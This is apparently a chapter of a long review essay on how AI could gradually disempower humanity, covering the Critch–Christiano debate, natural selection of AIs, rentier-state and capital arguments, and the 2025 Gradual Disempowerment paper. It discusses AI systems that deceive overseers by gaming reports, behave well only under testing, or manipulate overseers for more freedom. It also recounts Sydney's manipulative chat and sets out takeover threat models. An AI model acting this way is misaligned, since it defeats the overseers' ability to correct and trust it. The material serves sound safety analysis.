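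Christiano replied that this explained how the subculture might stay ahead, but not how it got ahead. He also thought it contradicted the original stories, in which companies compete for profit, because a company that gave up profit to help others produce more would lose to companies that didn't. He asked Critch to imagine that the United States and China both have industries that make widgets. Critch seemed to be saying that the two industries would cooperate better than the two countries. But Christiano argued that an American company that gave its methods to Chinese companies would do worse than one that sold them for as much as it could get, and that selling them would also benefit the United States. He wanted one concrete example of cooperation that would let the producers overwhelm the societies around them.

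Critch came closest to identifying an advantage for companies that want production for its own sake when he suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. Economists know that when one monopoly supplies another and each adds its own markup, both can earn more by agreeing on lower prices. But their shareholders earn more too, so two companies with perfectly loyal AI would make the same deal, and companies that want production for its own sake would have no advantage over them.

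Critch then restated his concern in more general terms. He argued that the parts of an institution that succeed in bargaining with other institutions will be the fast and simple ones, which care less about human existence than the institution as a whole does. Such a part can grow until it controls the institution, even if every step it takes looks good for the institution on its own. This would be a serious danger if it happened, but the description is still general, and Christiano did not get the example he wanted in the thread. Critch said he planned to gather the main confusions into a new post.

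### Two accounts of a similar failure

Critch's post reminded Christiano to publish a failure story of his own, which he had written some months earlier. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* appeared in April 2021. An outer alignment failure occurs when developers train a system towards a goal that is not quite what they want, and an inner alignment failure occurs when the system ends up with a different goal from the one they trained it towards. Christiano assumed that inner alignment turned out to be a surprisingly small problem, that alignment in general was somewhat harder than he expected, and that society handled AI more competently than he expected. The story's outcome was still worse than the one he expected in reality, mainly because he thought people would have more time to solve these problems and would make more progress.

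In the comments, Critch asked whether the title referred to the individual machines or to all of them together. Christiano said every machine was misaligned. Each one searches for plans whose results people will judge good in hindsight, and together they produce a world that looks good in hindsight. The chief executive in Christiano's 2019 scenario, which optimises its own reports to the cement board, would be such a machine.

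Critch described the Production Web in almost the opposite way. He wrote that, if he had to use the language of alignment, he would call the web as a whole misaligned with human culture, but each part aligned well enough with the people who dealt with it that they let it keep running. He saw a danger that people would set the standard for "well enough" too low.

One reader thought the practical difference between Critch's and Christiano's stories was whether constant vigilance could save people. Systems that honestly pursue a slightly wrong goal, such as a complicated measure of profit, might be safe for a long time if people monitored them closely, built good institutions and reduced the pressure to compete. Critch's approach seemed to leave room for this. Christiano usually thought it was easier to fix the machines, and in his story vigilance works for a while and then fails catastrophically.

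Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised new work in the Alignment Newsletter, found Critch's and Christiano's stories quite similar and thought both described a plausible failure. Critch framed his as a failure of coordination, and Christiano framed his as a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought each story needed both failures, and that neither story would seem very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe. He guessed that one more technical researcher would do slightly more good by working on intent alignment, but thought it mattered more which subject the researcher found interesting.

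Critch wrote that he agreed with Shah about the stories and, emphatically, that interest mattered more. This was a larger concession than it may seem. If the Production Web stops being plausible once intent alignment is good enough, it is an example of competition preventing people from making their AI systems reliably do what they want, or from keeping them that reliable. It would not illustrate the stronger claim that humanity could lose control even while every AI system reliably does what its operator wants. Critch came closest to stating his own position when he wrote "Failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem", which fits this reading. The subculture and the loyal but incompetent military systems are better examples of the stronger claim, but neither was in the stories that started the argument.

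### Where Critch and Christiano stopped

By the end, Critch and Christiano agreed on more than the tone of the early comments suggested. Both thought the world would be safer if people could reach mutually beneficial deals more often, and that AI might make this either easier or harder. Christiano accepted that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining. Critch accepted that, for any given release date, better alignment is an improvement. They even agreed on how cooperation compares with other ways of making humanity more capable, all of which also bring future problems closer. They ranked it above giving people bigger brains and below giving people and institutions more accurate beliefs. (Critch added that some beliefs fulfil themselves. People who become convinced that others will cheat may start to cheat too.)

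They still disagreed about whether AI systems would have coordination problems of a new kind. Christiano expected reasonably aligned systems to face much the same problems as people, so he thought it was generally more useful to study and improve how people and institutions already coordinate. Critch thought the problem for AI was different in kind and that technical work could also help people coordinate. He mentioned blockchains (shared digital ledgers that let strangers make agreements that execute automatically) as a modest example of a technical idea that had changed how people cooperate.

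They also disagreed about what the next researcher should work on. Critch repeatedly said he was not asking Christiano to stop working on alignment. But he thought another researcher like Christiano would do more good by studying interactions among many people and many AI systems, because those interactions would shape what people wanted their AI to do. He expected technology companies to work on making their systems obey anyway. Christiano answered that few people were working on alignment yet, that a field is hard to expand quickly, and that companies might be content with misaligned systems that passed every audit a person could understand.

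This stemmed from the 2020 dispute over whether alignment research mainly brings release dates forward. Christiano pointed out that companies in the Production Web choose less reliable technology because it can do more, although Critch had argued that reliability is the main factor in such decisions. Critch explained that he meant companies would wait until a system was reliable enough to give its owners a competitive advantage, a much lower standard than being safe for humanity. Christiano did not think they could settle this and was content to leave it to readers. Critch agreed, partly because non-disclosure agreements covered much of the relevant information about companies' plans.

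## Late 2021 to 2024: conflicting wants, selection and diffuse responsibility

In December 2021, some months after his thread with Critch, Christiano described a future that sounds much like the Production Web. Filan, the host of AXRP, had asked why people couldn't just take work back from AI systems that did it badly. Christiano told him to imagine 10 billion people alongside perhaps 100 billion machines of roughly human ability.

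He saw two obstacles. People would have no one else nearly as efficient to delegate to, so opting out would be a hard coordination problem. And by the time they were sure things were going badly, the machines might control whatever people would need to replace the machines. Almost all the actors in the world would then be machines that opposed the change.

Christiano expects little fighting by default, because he doesn't expect people to push back very hard. He expects them to understand less and less of what is going on. He compared them to someone who is very rich on paper but whose orders to subordinates never seem to have any effect, and who can't find out whom to hold responsible.

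He treated this as an alignment failure. He compared the machines to an employee who cares only about the next performance review. Such an employee can do a lot of good work, and if the employee fakes a week's figures, the manager can start judging their work by the month. Each such fix works, until the only failures left are slower or more elaborate than any the manager has seen. In the worst case, the machines all deceive people in a way that people never discover, or discover too late to change the reviews.

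Only Christiano's second obstacle requires disloyal machines. The cement board faces the first one even with a loyal chief executive.

Christiano thought alignment problems accounted for about half of the risk in the early transition to AI. The rest included wars that AI helps to start and changes in how people work out what they want, for instance because AI argues more persuasively than people do. If people in a world with AI and people in a world without it reached different views about what is good, he wouldn't know which to trust. People whose views had changed for the worse in this way would be happy with the result, so nobody would be in a position to correct it. Someone can therefore agree with Christiano about the Production Web and still think that intent alignment leaves much unsolved.

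### What does a divided person want?

Under Christiano's definition, an aligned system tries to do what a person, H, wants. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) objected that H usually wants several incompatible things. They modelled H as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and some procedure that turns the parts' wishes into actions. H can be a person, a company or a country. "What H wants" could then mean what the procedure produces, what the parts want, or what a better procedure would produce. Under most definitions of alignment, H either isn't aligned with itself or may not be.

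An AI that serves H has to resolve these conflicts somehow, even if its designers never considered them. Kulveit and Hadshar described three ways it might do so:

- **It follows the request.** Someone asks an assistant to make them more productive at work. The assistant makes them stop caring about friends, family, sport and art.
- **It serves the parts directly.** Someone asks for help choosing a holiday with their partner. The assistant simulates years of their inner dialogue, concludes that they really want to break up, and books somewhere horrible to bring on the quarrel.
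- **It learns a model of the whole person and makes every part of the model more powerful.** The result may then depend mostly on which values are easy for the system to represent.

The holiday example is awkward for Christiano's 2019 answer to Dai, in which an AI serves what its user would prefer on reflection.

Kulveit and Hadshar also discussed Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Most people took this as plain misalignment. But the reporter presumably also wanted a shocking story, which Sydney gave him. Part of Microsoft probably wanted attention, while another part feared bad publicity. Kulveit and Hadshar argued that any of Sydney's behaviour counts as aligned under some unstated rule for handling conflicting wants. They did not claim that Sydney was in fact aligned.

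This weakens an inference that Christiano and Kosoy had relied on in the 2021 thread, from an outcome people would hate to machines that weren't serving them. Suppose the cement directors want high profits, short meetings and a company they still control. A chief executive that gives them the first two at the expense of the third has served most of their wishes, and their later regret wouldn't show that it was working against them. The argument can't rescue the end of the Production Web story, because hardly any part of any director wants to run out of drinking water. It also cuts both ways. Until someone specifies how an AI treats conflicting wants, "aligned AI would prevent disempowerment" is as vague as "disempowerment would happen anyway". (Kulveit used the idea again in the 2025 debate.)

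One reader proposed avoiding the problem by building AI that does what people say and causes no damage, arguing that damage is easier to define than a good life. Another doubted this, because people disagree about whether uploading a mind kills the person and whether some kinds of surgery harm or improve people.

Kulveit and Hadshar did not think better bargaining between the parts was an obvious solution either. A market among values might favour those that take the least computation. They also cited Critch's theorem about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If its policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no party could do better without another doing worse, it must over time give priority to whichever party best predicts what the machine will observe. They found this somewhat cruel, since people's values could lose out because they were bad at forecasting.

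### Breeding chief executives

Even if each user's wants were clear, competition might influence which AI systems become common. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that the most successful systems would tend to have traits that harm people. Natural selection needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

1. **Variation.** Individuals differ in their traits.
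2. **Retention.** Later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others.

None of these three conditions requires genes. Hendrycks expected AI to meet them all, because companies would adapt systems to different jobs, build new systems from old ones, and copy whatever works. He thought the only open question was how strong the selection would be. Selection is stronger when systems adapt quickly, there are many variants, and competition is intense.

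One of Hendrycks's examples concerns the rules that companies give their AI systems. Most companies might tell their systems not to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its system not to get caught breaking it. The second system has every option the first has, and occasionally a more profitable illegal one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 per cent of AI chief executives follow the lax rule and that companies copy them 10 per cent more often than strict ones in each generation. The ratio of lax to strict systems after *n* generations is then (1/99) × 1.1^*n*. Lax systems make up a little over half after 50 generations and more than 99 per cent after 100. Hendrycks thought that many generations of AI might pass in minutes, whereas a human generation takes decades.

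Hendrycks called such traits "selfish", in a technical sense that requires no selfish intention. A system is selfish in this sense if it spreads its own information at the expense of others. The definition covers an AI that manipulates its overseers into giving it more freedom, but also one that puts people out of work or helps build infrastructure so complicated that only AI can run it.

The definition is broad enough that only some of Hendrycks's cases bear on whether obedient AI is enough. An AI that manipulates its overseers isn't intent-aligned, but a lax AI chief executive may be doing exactly what its owner asked. In one case that clearly does bear on the question, helpful systems make the world more complicated and people less capable, until people lose effective control, even though the systems only did what they were told. Hendrycks also rejected the view that aligning an AI to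 a person is all we need.

The main objection is that people choose which systems to copy. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accepted that AI might meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but compared its development to domestication. Breeders look ahead and select for traits they want, such as docility and obedience. They argued that companies buying AI will do the same, so even a fiercely competitive market might not favour selfish machines. They agreed with Hendrycks about what would follow if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human direction.

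Hendrycks had anticipated much of this in an appendix. He argued that people who appear to be in charge often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices are a form of natural selection. They also can't select against hidden behavior. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that lowered emissions during official tests, and an AI might likewise behave well only while someone was testing it.

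The first reply doesn't show that competition favours disloyalty. A cement company struggling to survive has all the more reason to want a chief executive that hands over the profits. But the breeder here is the company, not the town downwind of the kiln, and the company may well want a system that cuts corners and needs no staff. So domestication is a good answer to the fear that machines will evolve to betray their owners, if the owners can detect the betrayal, but a weak answer to the fear that loyal machines will spread because they let their owners do without everyone else. Boudry still took selection seriously. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he called it a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and one that works in computers as well as in living things.

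### When nobody is accountable

Later in 2023, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell addressed the same worry by focusing on responsibility. Their paper, *TASRA*, classifies the ways AI could harm society as a whole according to whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. Critch and Russell arranged these questions as a decision tree, much as safety engineers list the possible causes of a fault, so that the classification would cover every case.

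The first question in the tree is whether a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". The Production Web is Type 1 because many companies build it and none could have stopped it alone. According to Critch and Russell, an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy had no place for such cases because it was based on the assumption that a system's creators shared one intention.

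This gives a clear reason to study how systems interact, but it doesn't settle the argument with Christiano. The first question is about the people who made the machines, not whether the machines obeyed, so a Production Web would be Type 1 whether its AI was treacherous or obedient.

### People who accept the end of humanity

By October 2024 Critch had become much more pessimistic, and had a different explanation of why obedient AI might not help. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, gave an 80 per cent chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the end of 2029, and the following forecast for humanity:

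| Outcome | Probability | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out | 35% | 28 of the 35 points fall before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040 |
| People survive that stage, gradually cede control to AGI and die out | 50% | 40 of the 50 points fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050 |
| Humanity survives | 15% | |

Critch confirmed in the comments under the healthtech post that the first two outcomes don't overlap. By his figures, if humanity gets through the first stage, it still has a 77 per cent chance (50/65) of dying out in the second. Solving the problem of control would therefore only reduce the total risk from 85 per cent to about 77 per cent. In 2021 he had put the probability of a similar outcome at 10 per cent or more over the whole century.

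He called the second outcome "industrial dehumanization". He divided the economy into industries that machines need, such as mining, construction, utilities and freight, and industries that serve only people, such as health care, farming, education and entertainment. Once automation makes the first group self-sufficient, it can grow while the second shrinks. In this outcome, people eventually die from pollution, resource depletion, war or a combination of these.

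The industries are largely those of the 2021 stories, but Critch now saw the main cause as "successionism" rather than competition. Successionism is the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity. He expected between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate this replacement and to gain power as it went on, until they died too. Their AI systems may obey them perfectly, so better techniques for making AI obedient would not help.

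This answers Christiano more directly than Critch did in 2021. Christiano had asked why loyal machines would use up their owners' water. Critch could now answer that some owners wouldn't mind enough to stop them. These owners resemble the subculture Critch had described late in the thread. This answer also makes the disaster less of an accident, because a company that foresees human extinction and carries on bears some responsibility, even if many others do the same.

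The evidence is thin, though, because it consists of Critch's personal impressions of one profession. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thought that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, were willing to accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. He also used "successionism" broadly, to cover both people who think humanity deserves to be replaced and executives who fixate on short-term goals, whom he compared to oil executives ignoring climate change. Competition would produce many such executives, so the 2024 account may be closer to the 2021 one than the new word suggests.

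Critch also did not explain how such a small minority would prevail, which is much the same question Christiano had kept asking. One commenter pointed out that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power. The commenter thought the difficulty would be getting them to agree that extinction was approaching and on what to do about it, but that AI could help with both and a gradual process would leave years to use it. Another commenter doubted that industry would be what killed people, since technology advanced enough to run an economy without them could probably kill them much faster. Critch agreed about extinctions completed within the next decade but replied that his forecast ran to 2050.

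Critch's remedy was to strengthen the industries that serve people, so that they would have the money and the motive to lobby for human survival. He wanted humanity to act as a special interest group and capture its regulators. He had co-founded a company that uses AI to help patients research their conditions and prepare for appointments, and was spending only about a day a week on controlling AI.

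A commenter asked how people could keep regulators on their side without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that people would have to keep some of that power. He chose health care partly because people still have influence there as customers. But customers have influence only while they have money to spend, and most people get their money by working.

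## Arguments from lost labour leverage and from oil states

If most people get their money by working, they may get a good deal of their political influence the same way. The government taxes the cement workers' wages, and the company loses money every day they stay away from the kiln, so both have a reason to keep them fairly content. Several writers have argued that AI will remove that reason even if every system is perfectly loyal to its owner. Their argument runs roughly like this:

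1. Rulers and firms treat ordinary people well partly because they need their work, their taxes and their obedience.
2. AI will supply the work, the revenue and the enforcement instead.
3. Rulers and firms will then gain little by treating people well.
4. The good treatment will not long outlast the gain.

Most of this argument is empirical. Historians and political scientists can study whether rulers treat people well because they need them, and whether they continue to do so once they no longer need them. The claim that machines can replace workers, taxpayers and soldiers is a forecast about technology. Only step 3 comes close to following logically, but it falls short because a ruler who can lose an election still gains by pleasing voters.

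Workers can lose their leverage without any AI disobeying the people it acts for. For example, an AI chief executive could be told to dismiss kiln workers, and an AI police force could be told to clear their pickets.

### Why democracy arrived with industry

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Ben Garfinkel (2021) pointed out that states have existed for about five thousand years, while democracy has been spreading for only about two hundred. Trends of that length sometimes reverse. European witch-hunting, for example, took off in the early sixteenth century and had essentially vanished by the early eighteenth.

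Garfinkel explained the rise of democracy using the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their account, elites resist democracy because commoners may vote to take their wealth, and elites give way when they fear voters less or fear a revolt more. Industrialisation had both effects. Commoners can divide a landlord's estate among themselves, but a car factory is worth much less in pieces, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also benefit from the schools that voters demand. Meanwhile, workers moved to cities, where crowds form easily, and states came to depend on mass armies whose conscripts could refuse to serve.

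Automation would undo much of this. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force, and machines could put down protests. Garfinkel thought that elites would also have more to lose from elections, because a large class living on welfare might well vote for radical redistribution. He estimated a roughly 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies. He later said not to take the figure too seriously. One commenter asked how often two-century trends reverse, and suggested staying closer to even odds until someone had counted.

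Garfinkel admitted that such theories are very hard to confirm and that this one leaves out culture. The theory also explains why elites granted the vote, but an elite that already has to win elections would need to take the vote away, which may be considerably harder than never granting it.

### When money can buy talent

In December 2024 Rudolf Laine, who writes as L Rudolf L, published *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Laine started from the observation that rich people currently find it surprisingly difficult to turn money into excellent work. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX was founded and funded it much better for most of its history, yet SpaceX is far ahead. Talented people are rare and hard to recognise, and many of them care about things other than pay. An AI system that does the same work has none of these drawbacks,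 since anyone with enough computing power can run another copy. Laine concluded that money will buy results more reliably than ever, while people who start with no money will lose their main way of acquiring power.

Laine gave three reasons why states have treated people better over the past few centuries: Enlightenment ideas, growing wealth, and competition that rewarded states for having free, educated and prosperous citizens. He expected AI to increase wealth and affect the ideas in some complicated way, but to end the competitive reward for having such citizens.

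Poverty was not his main prediction, because people might live very well on gifts, even though they would have no means of insisting on them. He calculated that if American billionaires gave 1 per cent of their wealth to foreigners, that wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow about 70,000-fold, before the gift came to $500,000 for everyone on Earth. An economy that doubled every six months would grow that much in eight years.

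### Mobility, incentives and concentration

Laine developed the argument with Luke Drago in a series of essays. Drago and Laine (2025) make at least three claims in *The Intelligence Curse*, any one of which could be true without the others.

They expect social mobility to stop. In their account, large firms first hire fewer juniors, because an AI system does the work for perhaps $10,000 a year, and then automate upwards until only the top executives remain. Employment figures can so far test only the early part of this prediction. Starting a company no longer offers outsiders a way up either, because investors can pay for AI systems to do it instead. A family's position then depends on what it owned when the change happened, and someone might be powerful because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. Because this claim is about people's relative positions, it could come true even in a generous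 democracy.

Drago and Laine argue that a government funded by taxes on AI companies gets no return from educating people. Some people reply that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well still want them, but nobody with money will have an incentive to fund the schools. Competition between countries makes this worse, since a state that spends its AI revenue on a basic income may fall behind one that spends it on more AI.

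They cite work by McInnes and colleagues on bronze and iron as a military precedent. Bronze weapons were very effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, after which power spread and inequality fell. AI could resemble either metal. Large data centres are scarce, like bronze, but cheap drones may not be.

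In their third claim, about power concentration, Drago and Laine expect AI laboratories to collect rent from the whole economy by selling AI labour to every other firm, until the laboratories have economic power that only states had before. This claim assumes that a few organisations control the best systems. The claim about state incentives could hold even if thousands of competing firms each owned their AI, because those firms could still have no use for workers.

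### The evidence from oil

The "curse" in the title comes from countries that live off natural resources. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani set out the theory of such states in *The Rentier State* (1987). Beblawi defines a rentier state as one where rents dominate the economy and come from abroad, only a few people generate them, and the government is their main recipient. Such a government hands out money instead of collecting it, and citizens who pay little tax have a weaker claim to a say in how it governs.

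Writers in the rentier-state tradition expect rulers to pacify the population with generous welfare rather than neglect it, as the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain in a passage that Drago and Laine quote. The prediction of neglect comes mainly from later formal models, in which a small elite keeps the rents because it doesn't need a domestic economy. An AI economy that followed the first pattern would leave citizens comfortable but without influence, while one that followed the second would leave many of them destitute.

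Michael Ross tested the political half of the theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He found that states that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He also found at least tentative support for three explanations: governments used low taxes and high spending to relieve pressure for accountability, they spent more on security forces, and their people did not move into the industrial and service jobs that make a population harder to ignore. The third explanation is close to the argument about AI.

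Comparisons between countries can mislead, though, because oil states differ from others in many ways besides oil, and some were autocracies before they produced any. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed individual countries over time, using data going back to the nineteenth century, to test whether they became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such decline, and many of their tests even suggested a small benefit to democracy.

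Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the curse does appear in Haber and Menaldo's data if one allows for a change around 1980. In the 1970s many governments took over oil industries that foreign companies had run, so the rents began to reach the rulers. If they are right, it matters a great deal who collects the income from AI. But the resource curse is a contested finding, so it is a weak basis for a confident forecast about AI.

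These studies measure democracy rather than how well people live. On welfare, the most useful comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* comes from Eibl and Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

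Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to credible threats of revolt. The sultan did not need his subjects' work for revenue, but he had to keep them from rebelling. This suggests that rulers will neglect their people only if the people lose both the leverage of their labour and the ability to threaten their rulers. Drago and Laine expect people to lose that second ability too, because AI surveillance would spot threats early and armed drones could defeat uprisings. They may be right, but this is a forecast about policing that evidence from oil states cannot confirm.

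Their example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weaker. They ask how a country with over $24 trillion in untapped minerals can be so poor, but untapped minerals produce no income, and the country has also been through long and terrible wars.

### Norway

Norway is the standard counterexample. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each inhabitant, and its people are among the richest and happiest in the world. Drago and Laine attribute this to the good government Norway already had when it discovered oil. The country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a capable civil service. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic avoided this harm. Drago and Laine conclude that few states could follow Norway,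 though the same finding is fairly good news for states that are already well-run democracies.

Norway also weakens their suggestion that people will know the curse is taking hold when state revenues look more like those of resource states. By their own figures, Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Congo gets about a third from mining. Yet the two countries treat their people very differently, so the share of revenue by itself predicts very little.

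Still, Norway is only a partial test of what AI might do. Most of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and it needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so its voters have leverage besides the vote. No resource state has ever been able to do without its people altogether. Oil also runs out, which gives even selfish rulers a reason to develop other industries, but Drago and Laine point out that AI won't run out. And oil states sell to foreign customers who have money because they work. If AI replaced workers everywhere, it's less clear who those customers would be.

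### Would owning shares be enough?

People who lose their wages could live on property instead, as in Bostrom's multipolar economy. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued against relying on this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. He wrote it in May 2024 and reposted it on LessWrong after an essay on capital's role had started a discussion there.

Millidge compared humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed enormous investment, so they should have come out on top. Within one or two centuries they had become a minor force at best. He gave five reasons why the same could happen to human owners:

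- **Capital changes form.** Wealth moved from land to factories, and it may move again to computing power or to AI systems themselves.
- **Nobody can buy a share of everything.** Most growth comes from new firms, which an index of established companies leaves out. Many industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they never needed an aristocrat's money.
- **Owners cannot capture all the value.** A landlord knew what a field would yield as farmland but not what a mill on it would earn, so he charged too little and the mill owner kept the difference.
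- **Small losses compound.** If newcomers keep even 1 per cent of new wealth in each round, they own part of the next round's capital too.
- **Owners control little.** Managers know far more about a company than its investors do, and AI managers would know more still.

The argument from compounding is less decisive than Millidge makes it sound, because it depends on how much of their new earnings people would lose, and nobody knows that. Suppose people begin with all the capital, and each time the economy doubles they lose a fixed fraction of their capital's new earnings. If they lose 1 per cent, their share of all capital falls by half a per cent per doubling, and they still own about 94 per cent when the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If they lose half, which is closer to Millidge's guess about past incumbents, they own about 2 per cent by then.

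In the Industrial Revolution, the share of wealth that aristocrats lost went to other people. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, AI systems would have to keep wealth for themselves, and a system that does so against its principal's wishes isn't intent-aligned. A commenter on the LessWrong version made this point using Millidge's analogy. If aligned AI is competitive, aristocrats who own a given share of the capital also have that share of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Such an owner would have no trouble with disloyal managers and would know as much as any rival. Tom Davidson later made a similar argument about AI investors. Millidge's remedy fits this objection fairly well, since he wants people to prevent AI populations that can trade and support themselves independently, and he sees little direct economic incentive to build them.

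Other commenters disputed the history. One said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. Another replied that revolutions removed the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. A third asked for statistics on what typically happened to aristocrats, but nobody supplied them.

Even Millidge thought that people might live in great abundance while their share shrank towards zero. The opposing argument is that shareholdings, taxes and good AI fund managers would preserve that share too. This argument seems to me stronger than his on whether loyal AI could keep its owners rich, but it gives much less reason to think that people who own nothing would keep their share. They would depend on taxes, which again raises the question of why the state would go on taxing the rich for their benefit.

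### *Capital in the 22nd Century*

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took up the position of those people in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published at the end of December 2025. They began with Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because extra capital is not much use without workers to use it, just as a third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. When the rich accumulated capital, its returns therefore fell and wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports this view, at least for the United States.

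Once robots can use the hammers, this correction stops. Capital keeps its value as it multiplies, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns it. Trammell and Patel measure the result with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything:

| What people in the United States hold | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
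| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Publicly traded shares | Well over 0.9 |

Income would be distributed much as shares are now. The highest Gini coefficient for income recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. A cheap house, the main asset of many poorer families, would contribute almost nothing to an automated economy. Inequality could then keep rising, because the wealthy can also invest in private companies closed to everyone else. Such companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now.

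Eventually, nearly everything belongs to those who start richest, save most and take the right amount of risk. In 2013, Christiano found it reassuring that patient investors would come to own the future. Trammell and Patel describe much the same process but consider it a problem, because very few people would be in a position to be patient.

Their main remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, which countries would have to coordinate. Fast growth makes it much easier to escape a tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investor sends all new investment to the second country, it will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after eight or nine years at an interest rate of 5 per cent, but in less than a year at 100 per cent.

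Trammell and Patel also answer Garfinkel. They argue that, as long as democracy lasts, redistribution should become easier because governments will no longer need to reward hard work. Power may also come from being able to destroy things, as well as from being needed to produce them. Finally, they suggest that people might find a deliberate way to keep power widely shared, just as they took to the gym to stay fit after giving up physical work. The idea is ingenious, but Trammell and Patel do not say what this would involve, and a government with an AI police force would have good reason to suppress it.

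In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputed the essay's claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global capital tax is essentially the only remedy. He also found it hard to track how its many assumptions fitted together, from how fast equipment wears out to who really pays a tax. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson found it contradictory for the essay to assume both that AI dominates everything and that property law stays stable. He also pointed out that people found new work when their labour was no longer needed in farming.

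In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI developments, accepted that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, including the unstated ones. But he asked why anyone should expect humans to keep owning the capital, or to control the future at all, once robots multiply without limit. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) focused on how to share the gains among people. They compared proposals for doing so but set aside how the state would raise the money.

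### All of humanity, or those without capital?

Mowshowitz's question distinguishes these arguments more clearly than their conclusions do. Trammell and Patel describe a loss for people without much capital, as does the claim about social mobility, but in both cases humans still own everything. Garfinkel's argument and the one about state incentives describe a wider threat, to everyone outside the ruling group. A dentist with substantial investments keeps them only while the state protects her property, and a ruler who can ignore the unemployed can probably ignore her too.

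Millidge's argument is about all humans, but it depends mostly on AI systems accumulating wealth for themselves. If every system serves its principal, the only problem left is that it is hard to control a business one doesn't understand, which is the same problem the cement board has.

The argument from lost leverage gives good reason to think that obedient AI would not be enough to protect most people. It does not by itself show that humanity would lose control, because some people would still be giving the orders. Laine later added a note to his essay saying that he was mainly worried about humanity's collective position and less about inequality between humans. For inequality to become a collective loss of control, something must also weaken the people at the top. Drago and Laine suggest that much of the economy could eventually run in loops without human consumers, but the owners in their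 account are "likely human-controlled (at least for a while)", and they say little about how that control would end. Christiano's question about the Production Web also applies here. If the machines are loyal, why would the owners' wealth stop serving the owners? The January 2025 paper, which also drew on rentier states, tried to answer this question by examining how losses in the economy, culture and the state might reinforce one another.

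## The January 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment

The arguments about wages and oil mostly leave somebody in charge, even if only the people who own the machines. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the owners could lose their influence too. Jan Kulveit, who had earlier written about people with conflicting wants, and Raymond Douglas wrote the paper with Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger (Critch's co-author on ARCHES) and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto.

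"Gradual Disempowerment" describes a scenario in which machines become better and cheaper than people at one role after another, including making decisions, creating art and keeping someone company. Anyone who resists the pressure to use them eventually loses out to those who give in. The scenario requires neither a sudden jump in what AI can do nor AI systems that conspire.

### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

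| | Claim | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People influence large systems such as economies and governments, which broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this | Observation |
| 2 | People keep these systems aligned explicitly, for instance by voting, and implicitly, because the systems need their work and thought | Explanation of the present |
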